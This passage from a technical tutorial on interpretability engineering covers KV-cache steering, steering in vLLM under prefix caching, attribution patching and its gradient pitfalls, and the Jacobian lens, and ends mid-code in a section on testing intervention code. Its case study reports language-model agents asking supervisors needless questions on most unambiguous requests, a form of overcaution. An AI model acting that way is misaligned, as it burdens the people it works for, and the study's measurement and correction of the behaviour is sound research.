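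The key vector S_k may also contain an artefact. Prompts with reasoning are longer, and models with rotary positions, such as Llama, rotate each key by its position before storing it. If the code takes keys from the cache, part of S_k therefore reflects the difference in length. Values are not rotated. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, varying c_k from 0 to 0.4 made little difference to accuracy, so most of the steering effect probably comes from the values.

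On an H100 GPU, ordinary steering took about 15 milliseconds per token, compared with about 10 for both cache steering and the unsteered model. Most of the extra 5 milliseconds probably comes from the software, because adding one vector is a tiny calculation. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), a system that builds interpretability code into vLLM, increased the time per token by 1.2% when steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 154% for nnsight and 443% for TransformerLens.

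A one-time edit can't adapt if the steering turns out too strong for a particular sentence. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, adjust it at each token instead. They multiply the cached keys of the user's instruction by a factor α, which multiplies the attention scores for those tokens by α as well. The method then compares the steered and unsteered predictions. It accepts the steered one only if

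```
p(steered choice) ≥ β × p(unsteered choice)
```

where both probabilities come from the unsteered model. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again. With β = 0.5 and an unsteered favourite at 60%, for example, a steered choice that the unsteered model gives 20% would fail. On the same kind of instructions that Senthil Kumar tested, the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied rose from 73.5% to 78.8%, while generation slowed by about 16%. The method skips the steered pass when the unsteered model's second choice is already too unlikely to be accepted.

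### How long the hook stays active

How long a hook stays active can affect what an experiment tests. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) changed activations inside a model and then asked the model whether its computation had changed. If the hook is still active while the model reads the question, it may distort the question too. A "yes" could then be a response to the distorted question rather than a report about the earlier change.

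Ferrara therefore used two durations. In one condition, the hook stays active while the model processes the question, and in the other it stops before the question begins. In the second condition, the change can affect the answer only through the keys and values already in the cache or through text the model wrote while the hook was active, so the program has to keep the cache between the two stages. If it removed the hook and processed the whole conversation again, the edited keys and values would be lost, and the run would no longer test whether they affect the answer.

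The models did not detect the change under either duration. Ferrara scored their answers with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. AUROC was exactly 0.500, the same as guessing, for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B under both durations. But each result rests on only 12 or 10 pairs of runs, and Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, so this comparison could hardly have revealed an effect of duration. A larger test on three models, with 1,113 pairs and several layers and component types, also found no detection under either duration.

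A simple classifier recognised the change in the activations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. The results therefore support the claim that these models don't report such changes, but they don't show what effect the hook's duration has in a model that can report them.

### Steering some requests in a batch

In a serving engine, one forward pass can combine one user's prompt with the next token of several others. A hook that adds `c * v` to the whole tensor would steer every request in the batch. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that avoids this. A configuration file sets the steering method, strength, layers and vector, and each request can override these settings. The plugin adds its code to vLLM's GPU worker, the process that runs the model, and can also capture hidden states, queries and keys. The tool described in *vLLM plugin for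 interacting with activations during inference* also takes its settings with each call.

One way to mix requests is to give every row of the batch its own strength. Suppose request A has a six-token prompt and no steering, while B and C are each generating one token with strengths of 4 and −2. The batch has eight rows:

```
rows:       A  A  A  A  A  A  B   C
strength:   0  0  0  0  0  0  4  −2
```

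By default, vLLM Hook builds its operations into the engine's CUDA graphs. It can also use PyTorch forward hooks, but these run only in the slower eager mode, which does without the graphs. Because a replay doesn't run Python, an ordinary Python number in a recorded operation would keep its original value. A tensor at a fixed memory address can change, so the strengths can go there:

```python
strength = torch.zeros(max_rows, 1, device="cuda")   # created once

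h += strength[:h.shape[0]] * v                       # recorded in the graph

strength.zero_()                                     # before every replay
strength[steered_rows, 0] = row_strengths
```

The last two lines must run before every pass because requests join and leave the batch. If the code skipped them once, request B's strength could apply to another user's text.

Blum and colleagues use a similar design in OrigaMI, with one bit for each combination of request and intervention. With no steering active, its output matched ordinary vLLM's token for token. Across nine interventions and four models, throughput fell by 1.84% on average. *EasySteer* (2025) introduces a steering framework built on vLLM, which was about as fast for simple steering. But Blum and colleagues found that its more complex interventions have to run partly outside the CUDA graph, which cut throughput by up to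 39%.

### When two experiments share a cache

Prefix caching relies on requests with the same opening tokens having identical keys and values for those tokens, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) explains, but steering breaks that assumption.

vLLM divides the cache into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and stores only full blocks for reuse. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it identifies each block by a hash of three things: the previous block's hash, the tokens in the block, and any extra values that make the block unique. The extra values include the ID of a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) and hashes of images, but the page lists nothing for a steering vector. An unsteered request can therefore receive keys and values from a steered one.

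Suppose a researcher tests strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 4 on the same 40-token prompt, steering only the prompt. The run at strength 0 fills two cache blocks with the first 32 tokens. Later runs reuse those blocks, so the hook processes and steers only the last 8 tokens, and the vector looks weak at every strength. If the run at strength 4 came first, the baseline would reuse 32 steered positions.

Steering only generated tokens doesn't fully avoid the problem. In an example on vLLM's page, a request has a six-token prompt and generates three tokens, with four tokens per cache block. At the end, the cache holds blocks for positions 0–3 and 4–7, and the second block includes two generated tokens, at positions 6 and 7. A request that repeats only the prompt can't match that block, but a follow-up question that includes the model's first reply can.

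The simplest solution is to turn prefix caching off. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that caching has been on by default since vLLM version 0.6.0, so the researcher has to set `enable_prefix_caching=False`. If many requests share a long prompt, turning caching off can reduce the number that fit in GPU memory at once. For an L4 GPU running Llama-3.1-8B, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation* gives a calculated maximum of 15 requests of 4,096 tokens without sharing, compared with 139 if they share 90% of their tokens.

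A better option for large experiments is vLLM's `cache_salt`, a string that enters the hash of the first block and, through the chain of hashes, affects all later blocks. vLLM offers it to keep users' caches apart, but it can also separate interventions:

```python
request["cache_salt"] = f"{vector_hash}|layer=6|c={c}|prompt-only"
```

Requests with the same intervention can still share cached blocks. The salt string must include everything that affects the activations, including the policy and the method. Ko and colleagues don't mention prefix caching in their description of vLLM Hook, so its users should set the salt themselves or turn the cache off. Blum and colleagues say OrigaMI doesn't yet support different interventions on requests with the same cached prefix.

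*Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) proposes a more general solution for programs that delete or move parts of the cache. Its search tree distinguishes cached states by the operations that produced them as well as by their tokens, so a request can reuse a state only if that state is equivalent to the one the request needs. A steering plugin could automatically distinguish cached states in the same way.

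To check for cache contamination, a researcher can run a prompt with steering, run it again without steering, and compare the second run's logits with those from an unsteered run under a new salt. The steered run has to come first. If an earlier unsteered run had already filled the cache, the later unsteered run would reuse its clean blocks and pass the test, but the steered run would be wrong because it had reused them too. Comparing results from an empty and a filled cache without steering is also useful. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) points out that evaluations of prefix caching usually report speed and memory but not whether the same request still gets the same answer.

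## Gradients through model internals: attribution patching and the Jacobian lens

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation it replaces. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small, testing every attention head at every position takes 1,440 passes, and testing every MLP neuron takes 368,640. A full sweep is impractical in larger models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Gradients can estimate all these effects at once with little compute.

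### One gradient for every patch

Let a be an activation in the corrupted run, a' its counterpart from the clean run, and M the metric (say, the logit difference) as a function of that activation. The true effect of the patch is M(a') − M(a). A Taylor expansion around a gives:

```
M(a') = M(a) + (a' − a) · ∇M(a) + higher-order terms
```

Attribution patching drops the higher-order terms:

```
estimated effect = (a' − a) · ∇M(a)
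```

Suppose a is (2, 1), a' is (2.5, 0) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.4, so the patch should raise the logit difference by about 0.4.

One backward pass computes the gradient of a single number with respect to every activation in the model. Attribution patching therefore takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. A backward pass takes as much compute as one to two forward passes, so the total is at most about four forward passes' worth, however many components the researcher scores.

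The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch. When clean activations are patched into a corrupted run, taking the gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of noising instead. The tensor shapes are the same either way, so this mistake won't cause a shape error.

### Keeping gradients at internal points

This code scores the MLP output at every layer and position of GPT-2, where `clean` and `corrupted` are tokenized prompts that line up token for token:

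```python
acts = []

def keep(module, args, output):
    acts.append(output)                  # no detach() and no clone()

handles = [b.mlp.register_forward_hook(keep) for b in model.transformer.h]
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**clean)
    source, acts = acts, []
    logits = model(**corrupted).logits[0, -1]
finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()

grads = torch.autograd.grad(logits[paris] - logits[rome], acts)
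scores = [((s - a.detach()) * g).sum(-1)
          for s, a, g in zip(source, acts, grads)]
```

PyTorch records a graph of the operations in the forward pass and follows it backwards to compute gradients. Calling `.backward()` stores gradients only in the graph's leaves, such as the weights, so to get an activation's gradient in `.grad`, a hook has to call `output.retain_grad()` before the backward pass. `torch.autograd.grad` returns the requested gradients directly and avoids filling `.grad` for every weight, which would take another 16 GB for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters.

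Several habits from the earlier hooks break the graph:

| What the code does | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs the corrupted prompt under `no_grad`, or uses `generate`, which turns gradients off | error |
| Saves `output.detach()` | error |
| Saves `output.clone()` while the model continues from `output` | error, or `.grad` stays `None` with `retain_grad()` |
| Returns a detached tensor from a hook on another module | no error, but gradients before that module are incomplete |
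| Edits the activation in place after saving it | often no error, but the saved activation is the edited one |
| Edits it through `.data` | no error, but the backward pass may use the wrong values |

The detached return value is the hardest mistake to notice. Suppose an early activation raises the metric by 0.5 per unit through the residual stream and by 0.3 through a later MLP. If a hook on that MLP returns a detached tensor, the gradient falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the heat map still looks reasonable. This can happen when a researcher splices in an SAE and computes its reconstruction under `no_grad`. PyTorch raises an error if an in-place edit overwrites a value that the backward pass needs, but it can't detect edits made through `.data`. Returning a new tensor, as in `return output + c * v`, avoids both problems.

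Computing gradients also takes more memory, because PyTorch keeps intermediate results until the backward pass, when it would otherwise free most of them as soon as the next operation had used them. With eager attention, keeping the attention probabilities of an 8,192-token prompt for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 137 GB. Fused attention recomputes the probabilities during the backward pass instead of storing them. The last line of the code calls `a.detach()` because a list of scores that still had their graphs would keep every prompt's activations in memory.

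Gradients much smaller than 0.00000006 also round to zero in fp16. Multiplying the metric by 1,000 before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by 1,000 in fp32 afterwards can prevent this. Bf16 avoids the problem, but fp32 is still safer for ranking close scores.

### Testing a gradient with finite differences

A gradient predicts how much the metric changes after a tiny step, which the researcher can measure. For a direction u of length 1 and a small step ε:

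```
(M(a + εu) − M(a − εu)) / 2ε  ≈  ∇M(a) · u
```

This code makes the comparison at one layer of GPT-2. It takes the gradient with respect to a shift of zero, which equals the gradient with respect to the activation itself:

```python
model.double()
layer = model.transformer.h[6]

def metric(shift):
    def add(module, args, output):
        if isinstance(output, tuple):
            return (output[0] + shift,) + output[1:]
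        return output + shift
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(add)
    try:
        logits = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1]
    finally:
        handle.remove()
    return logits[paris] - logits[rome]

shape = (1, inputs.input_ids.shape[1], 768)
zero = torch.zeros(shape, dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(metric(zero), zero)

u = torch.randn(shape, dtype=torch.float64)
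u /= u.norm()
eps = 1e-4
with torch.no_grad():
    slope = (metric(eps * u) - metric(-eps * u)) / (2 * eps)
print(slope.item(), (grad * u).sum().item())
```

The test uses 64-bit numbers (fp64) because it subtracts two nearly equal values. Suppose the output is an entry of the residual stream near 3,000, the true slope is 0.5 and ε is 0.001. The two values then differ by 0.001, but neighbouring fp32 numbers near 3,000 are 0.00024 apart, so rounding alone can cause an error of 24%. In fp64 the spacing is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Converting the model to fp64 isn't always enough, because some code casts activations to fp32, as Hugging Face's Llama code does inside each normalisation.

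The test catches a stray `detach()` after the chosen layer, because the measured slope includes the paths missing from the gradient. It can't show whether the slope accurately predicts the effect of a large step, and patches are usually large steps.

### When the slope is misleading

Consider an attention head choosing between two tokens. If a patch changes only one key, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the attention weight follows a sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Let the metric be the weight itself, and let the patch move x from 5 to −5:

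```
gradient at 5:   σ(5) × (1 − σ(5))  =  0.9933 × 0.0067  =  0.0066
estimate:        −10 × 0.0066       =  −0.07
true change:     σ(−5) − σ(5)       =  0.0067 − 0.9933  =  −0.99
```

The head switches its attention almost completely, but the estimate is about 15 times too small because the curve is flat at the starting point. A finite-difference test at x = 5 would pass.

Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining image classifiers, fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path from one value to the other. With infinitely many points the result is exact. With a few points it depends on where they fall:

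| Gradient taken at | Average gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 | −0.07 |
| 5 and −5 | 0.0066 | −0.07 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.128 | −1.28 |
| 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 | 0.098 | −0.98 |

Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so five points take about five times as much compute as one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) needs no more passes than that, because it blends the two prompts' input embeddings and runs the model on each blend, which gives gradients for all components at once. But the path is then straight only at the input. Halfway between the two prompts, an activation in layer 8 may be far from halfway between its two values, so the average is no longer exact for that activation even with many points. Blending each internal activation separately avoids this, but needs new passes for every component or layer. *When Attribution Patching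 Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the compute required at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a' − a and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. In the sigmoid example this term is −0.33, which moves the estimate from −0.07 to −0.39. The new estimate is still wrong, but the added term is about five times as large as the original estimate, which is a clear sign that the original is unreliable. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.99.

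A second backward pass computes the correction without ever building H:

```python
g, = torch.autograd.grad(metric_value, a, create_graph=True)
Hd, = torch.autograd.grad((g * delta).sum(), a)
estimate = (g * delta).sum() + 0.5 * (Hd * delta).sum()
```

PyTorch's fused attention doesn't support second derivatives, so this correction needs the eager version. It also needs a separate calculation for each component, so Zhang and Wang apply it only to the components that the warning flags. With five steps, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the activation function next to the patch. Correcting MLP neurons with the activation function's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

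### How closely the estimates match real patching

Kramár and colleagues studied Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, as in the sigmoid example. Their fix recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

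The other is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 11%, the total estimate is about zero and the component falls to near the bottom of the ranking. The remedy is to run one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This helps most on a single pair of prompts, because cancellations tend to differ between prompts and matter less in an average over many pairs.

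With both fixes, the method (AtP\*) found the most important components with fewer forward passes than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tested. Their experiments measured how well it ranked components, not whether its estimates of effect size were right. They expected researchers to actually patch the top candidates, which removes false alarms. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound any effects the ranking missed.

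Hanna and colleagues scored the connections between a model's components (GPT-2 small has 32,491) and used the scores to choose circuits, which are small sets of connections meant to reproduce a behaviour on their own. On each of six tasks, scores from integrated gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching, and scores from the plain gradient had a lower one. But integrated gradients did not consistently have a smaller total error. The plain gradient ranked the full list of connections better, while integrated gradients did better on the few dozen most important ones. In a subject–verb agreement task, circuits chosen with the plain gradient failed completely when they had fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP.

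Integrated gradients also make it possible to use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions as the metric. Before the patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and the plain gradient would give every component a score of exactly 0.

Relevance patching needs only one backward pass but changes how the gradient flows. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, treat some factors as constants, using `.detach()` on purpose. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Relevance patching uses `x * Φ(x).detach()`, which has the same value but a gradient of Φ(x). Take a patch that moves x from −0.75 to 2:

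```
true change:          1.95 − (−0.17)  =  2.12
ordinary gradient:    2.75 × 0.0008   =  0.002
relevance patching:   2.75 × 0.227    =  0.62
```

The modified gradient still gives a poor estimate of the neuron's effect, but it no longer misses the neuron. Similar rules hold normalisation denominators constant and halve the gradient through products of two activations.

Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 name-completion prompts. These are some of the correlations, with the plain gradient first and relevance patching second:

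| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across all eight models, relevance patching was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, the better method explained only 30–39% of the variance in the real effects. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that are all ten times too small could still have a correlation of 1 with the real effects.

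Attribution patching's estimates can completely fail to match the true effects on a new architecture. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation between the two of 0.09, indistinguishable from zero, for π0.5, a model that controls robots. Attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the true effect was negative.

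Actually patching a small sample of components shows how accurate the estimates are for a given model and task, and can also improve them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) that the estimates' errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a sample of components and shift the remaining estimates by the median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time patching only the components with the largest estimates. The sample should therefore include components with small estimates, which are also where attribution patching can miss large effects.

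### Frozen gradients in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs modify gradients for a different purpose. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wanted to split each feature's activation into exact contributions from earlier features. This requires the path between two features to be linear, and a transformer has three kinds of non-linear operation in the way:

| Non-linear part | What the method does | What remains |
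|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | holds them at their values for this prompt | a fixed weighted sum of value vectors |
| Normalisation | holds the denominator fixed | subtracting a mean and multiplying by constants |
| MLPs | blocks the gradient and routes it through features instead | fixed directions written to the residual stream |

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that reads the residual stream at one layer and is trained to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Its outputs are imperfect, so the method adds the difference as a constant error term for each prompt, which makes every activation match the original model's.

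With everything else frozen, a source feature's contribution to a target is its activation times a constant weight, computed by a backward pass from the target. If three sources have activations of 2, 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, the target receives 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.2 from them. The target activates only if its total input exceeds its threshold. A good test of the code is whether the contributions of all features, token embeddings and error terms, plus any constant biases, add up to the target's input in the forward pass. Comparing the model's outputs would not reveal a missing `detach()`, because freezing changes only gradients. An ordinary finite-difference test would fail even for correct code, unless the perturbed runs also hold the frozen parts at their original values.

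The sum is exact for the computation that took place, but it doesn't predict the effect of every intervention, because changing a feature can also change where later heads attend. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention weights, which the method doesn't explain. They therefore checked their graphs by perturbing features in the original model. The results mostly agreed with the graphs in direction, with some deviations.

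### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens turns an activation in the middle of the model into a list of tokens, by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding W_U as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

```
logit lens:      softmax(W_U norm(h))
Jacobian lens:   softmax(W_U norm(J h))
```

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore insert a matrix J that converts a layer's coordinates to the final layer's. Suppose layer 6 stores "Mars" in the first entry of a two-number stream, and later layers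 move it to the second entry, where the unembedding reads it. The logit lens would miss "Mars" in the activation (1, 0), but a J that swaps the entries turns the activation into (0, 1), which the unembedding can read.

J is an average of Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry:

```
J = average of  ∂(final stream at position t') / ∂(stream at this layer, position t)
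```

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t' from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Each backward pass starts from one entry of the final stream, at all positions at once, and yields one row of J for every layer. GPT-2 small would need 768 passes per prompt, or 768,000 in total, though code can batch them. The published pseudocode sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, which makes J 64.5 times as large for 128-token prompts. The normalisation cancels this factor, but anyone porting the code who compares raw matrices would need to account for it.

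Averaging removes effects that depend on context, so a direction that promotes a word in half of the contexts and suppresses it equally in the others contributes nothing. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions with a strong and consistent effect. J also depends on the exact model. Because Neuronpedia's ready-made lens for Gemma was fitted on the base version, the experiments in *Silent Dissent* (2026) used a new one fitted on the instruction-tuned version, with code that matched the reference implementation to within 10⁻⁸.

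Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. On a question whose answer is "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produced fragments below about 58% of the model's depth. The Jacobian lens recovered the known intermediate step more often than the logit lens in all six sets of prompts, although the difference was small in two. Neither lens gave readable results in roughly the first third of the model.

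The lens also provides one direction per token for interventions. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test, they split each concept's vector into a small part that a few lens directions could rebuild, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. These swaps are better evidence than the readouts, since a list of plausible words can't show that the model uses them. The lens is limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black".

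Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, because they want the lens to show intermediate steps instead of an early guess at the output.

### A port to GPT-2

An amateur researcher reimplemented the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, measuring how high each lens ranked the token to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. In the early layers, its median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers.

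The port passed two checks. With J set to the identity matrix, its output exactly matched that of the logit lens. Its computed derivatives also agreed with a finite-difference test to within 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. The test used fp64 because large values in the late residual stream had obscured the signal in fp32.

The identity check shows that the normalisation and unembedding code treats both lenses alike. It can't detect an error in J because it replaces J with the identity matrix. The finite-difference test shows that the derivatives are right, but not that the code averages them over the right positions or applies the result correctly. Code that multiplied by the transpose of J could pass both tests, since the identity matrix is its own transpose. Comparing the finished matrix and a few readouts with those from Anthropic's released code would check for these errors.

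Even if the port is correct, its headline result doesn't contradict the paper, which found the same weakness at next-token prediction. A second result challenges the paper more. At layer 9, the Jacobian lens was also far worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, although its definition includes effects on later positions. But this test also measures prediction, and no experiment with the port tested whether the lens recovers unspoken intermediate steps or finds directions that change the answer.

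The first fit used 30 sequences, and a second with 150 gave nearly the same result. On Sonnet 4.5, ten sequences were enough to beat the other lenses at finding intermediates, so sample size is probably not the main problem. The choice of positions mattered much more. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but a similar exclusion made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5. Extreme activations at the start of the text may dominate the average in GPT-2, and a fit that excludes outliers more carefully might do better.

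With only the largest 1% of J's entries, the lens won the comparison at 7 of 11 layers. But its top prediction across all 60 prompts was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well on rank even if its predictions don't depend on the prompt.

GPT-2 may also be the wrong model for the question, because the logit lens works unusually well on it and a model this small may do few hidden reasoning steps for a lens to find. *JLence*, another independent reimplementation, covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which is a more suitable range. A fair comparison would use prompts with a known intermediate step that the model has been shown to need, and check whether swapping that step changes the answer.

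## Testing that an intervention happened as intended

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) examines why language-model agents ask needless questions, and an appendix lists five bugs in the team's code. In the experiment, an agent receives a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and replies with an action or a question. Four of the five models asked a question on 84–90% of the requests that only one item could match. The team trained probes to predict the question, pushed activations along the probe's direction to prevent it, and fine-tuned the models to ask less.

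| Fault | What exposed it | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| A port of OLMo-3 ignored context | a test that different prompts give different activations | probes and patches would have used meaningless activations |
| The program ran past the end of the model's turn | a comparison with the unedited model's earlier behaviour | every edit looked better than it was |
| An SAE received activations in the wrong coordinates | a suspicious error score, then an audit | never measured |
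| A wrapped model stayed on the CPU | an error at loading | none |
| The unedited model stayed in GPU memory while the edited one ran | an out-of-memory crash | none |

### A port that ignored context

The OLMo-3 port had left one attention weight unfilled. The team's test compared activations at the last position of different prompts and found them bit-identical. The last token of a chat prompt is always the same formatting token, so its activation is also always the same if attention brings in nothing from earlier tokens.

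A probe trained on these identical activations can't do better than chance, and patching an activation from one prompt into another changes nothing. The team could therefore have concluded that OLMo-3 doesn't represent the decision at this position. They first excluded the model, then added it back by wrapping Hugging Face's implementation. With the working version, pushing activations along the probe's direction made the model act in 72% of the cases where it had asked a needless question.

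The test only works if the prompts end in the same token. "The dog" and "The cat" would give different activations at the last position even if attention were broken.

The team also ran the opposite test. Their requests come in pairs with identical instructions but different items, so activations at the last token of the instruction must be identical within a pair. If a probe can distinguish the two requests at that position, there is a bug.

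### A missed end-of-turn token

On OLMo-3, the program that ran the agent did not stop at the end-of-turn token, so the reply included the name of the next speaker. "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user", which the program misread. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and every edit look better by comparison.

The main score was the relative fall in a supervisor's workload, and an edit had to achieve at least 50%. Suppose the true workload is 1.0 before an edit and 0.6 after it. If the bug raises only the first number, to 1.3, a failed edit passes:

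```
correct baseline:    (1.0 − 0.6) / 1.0  =  40%
broken baseline:     (1.3 − 0.6) / 1.3  =  54%
```

The team found the bug by checking whether the unedited model behaved as it had during data collection. They disclose that they knew during the audit that the bug had favoured their method. With the repaired code, fine-tuning all layers passed on OLMo-3, but their method of fine-tuning only selected layers failed because it also suppressed legitimate questions.

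After the repair, the rates of needless questions differed by at most 8 percentage points in all 13 evaluations. Chance alone can produce differences that large with about 100 such requests per evaluation, so this comparison would miss a milder parsing fault. Checking that every reply exactly matches the required format would be more sensitive.

### An SAE in the wrong coordinates

For Gemma, the team used a public SAE trained on the model's raw activations, but their software had already processed the model's weights. The SAE's reconstruction error was 8.65, compared with 1 for always predicting the average activation. This prompted an audit that found the mismatch, but fixing it only reduced the error to 8.58.

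Zavattari and colleagues explain that the paired prompts had broken the metric. It divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, and paired prompts have nearly identical activations. Suppose activations have length 100, the SAE's error has length 18, and the activations differ from their average by only 6:

```
relative to the variance:   18² / 6²   =  9.0
relative to the length:     18 / 100   =  0.18
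```

The team switched to a relative error, which was 0.18 on their activations.

A small denominator explains why both scores were high, but not why they were so close. If the variance was about the same before and after the fix, the squared error fell by less than 1%, so the mismatch may have been small. Gemma uses RMSNorm, and standard weight processing should leave the residual stream of such models unchanged. Comparing the captured activations directly with Hugging Face's would have shown whether the mismatch was small.

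### Which checks stopped a run

Three checks could block data collection:

- The generation and measurement code had to tokenize each prompt identically.
- The two prompts in a pair could differ only in their items.
- The simulated supervisor could not raise false alarms.

The paper's introduction credits blocking checks with catching all five bugs, but its appendix doesn't attribute any of them to these three checks. The context test found the OLMo-3 bug before it was made blocking in every probe run. An audit found the end-of-turn bug, the SAE bug was found because someone questioned a number, and the other two were found because the program stopped with an error. The false-alarm check could not fail in this study because the supervisor followed a fixed rule.

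A test with an exact expected result can safely stop a run, but a person needs to review comparisons between noisy rates. For this audit to be useful, the team had to read the unedited model's results before the results of any edit.

### Six tests of the intervention code

| Test | Expected result | Bugs it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | identical logits | saving from one position and writing to another; losing precision in storage |
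| Patch every position at one layer from the clean run | the clean run's logits | a hook that never fires; a patch that misses some prompts or positions |
| Edit one position | no change at earlier positions | a wrong index; an edit spread over the whole prompt; a missing causal mask |
| Measure the change in what the next layer receives | the intended vector at the chosen position, zero elsewhere | a wrong layer, sign or scale; a hook attached twice |
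| Count calls and edits while generating ten tokens | ten calls, and one edit if only the prompt should change | duplicate hooks; hooks that a CUDA graph skips |
| Remove the hook and run again | the original logits | leftover hooks; accidental changes to the weights |

This code runs the tests on GPT-2, apart from the count during generation, with `c` and `v` as before:

```python
clean = tok("The dog sat on the", return_tensors="pt").input_ids
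corrupted = tok("The cat sat on the", return_tensors="pt").input_ids
site, after = model.transformer.h[6], model.transformer.h[7]

def run(ids, edit=None):
    log = {"calls": 0}
    def change(module, args, output):
        log["calls"] += 1
        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        log["site"] = h.clone()
        if edit is not None:
            new = edit(h.clone())
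            return (new,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else new
    def receive(module, args):
        log["next"] = args[0].clone()
    handles = [site.register_forward_hook(change),
               after.register_forward_pre_hook(receive)]
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            log["logits"] = model(ids).logits
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()
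    return log

def steer(h):
    h[:, 3] += c * v
    return h

with torch.no_grad():
    plain = model(clean).logits
a, b = run(clean), run(corrupted)
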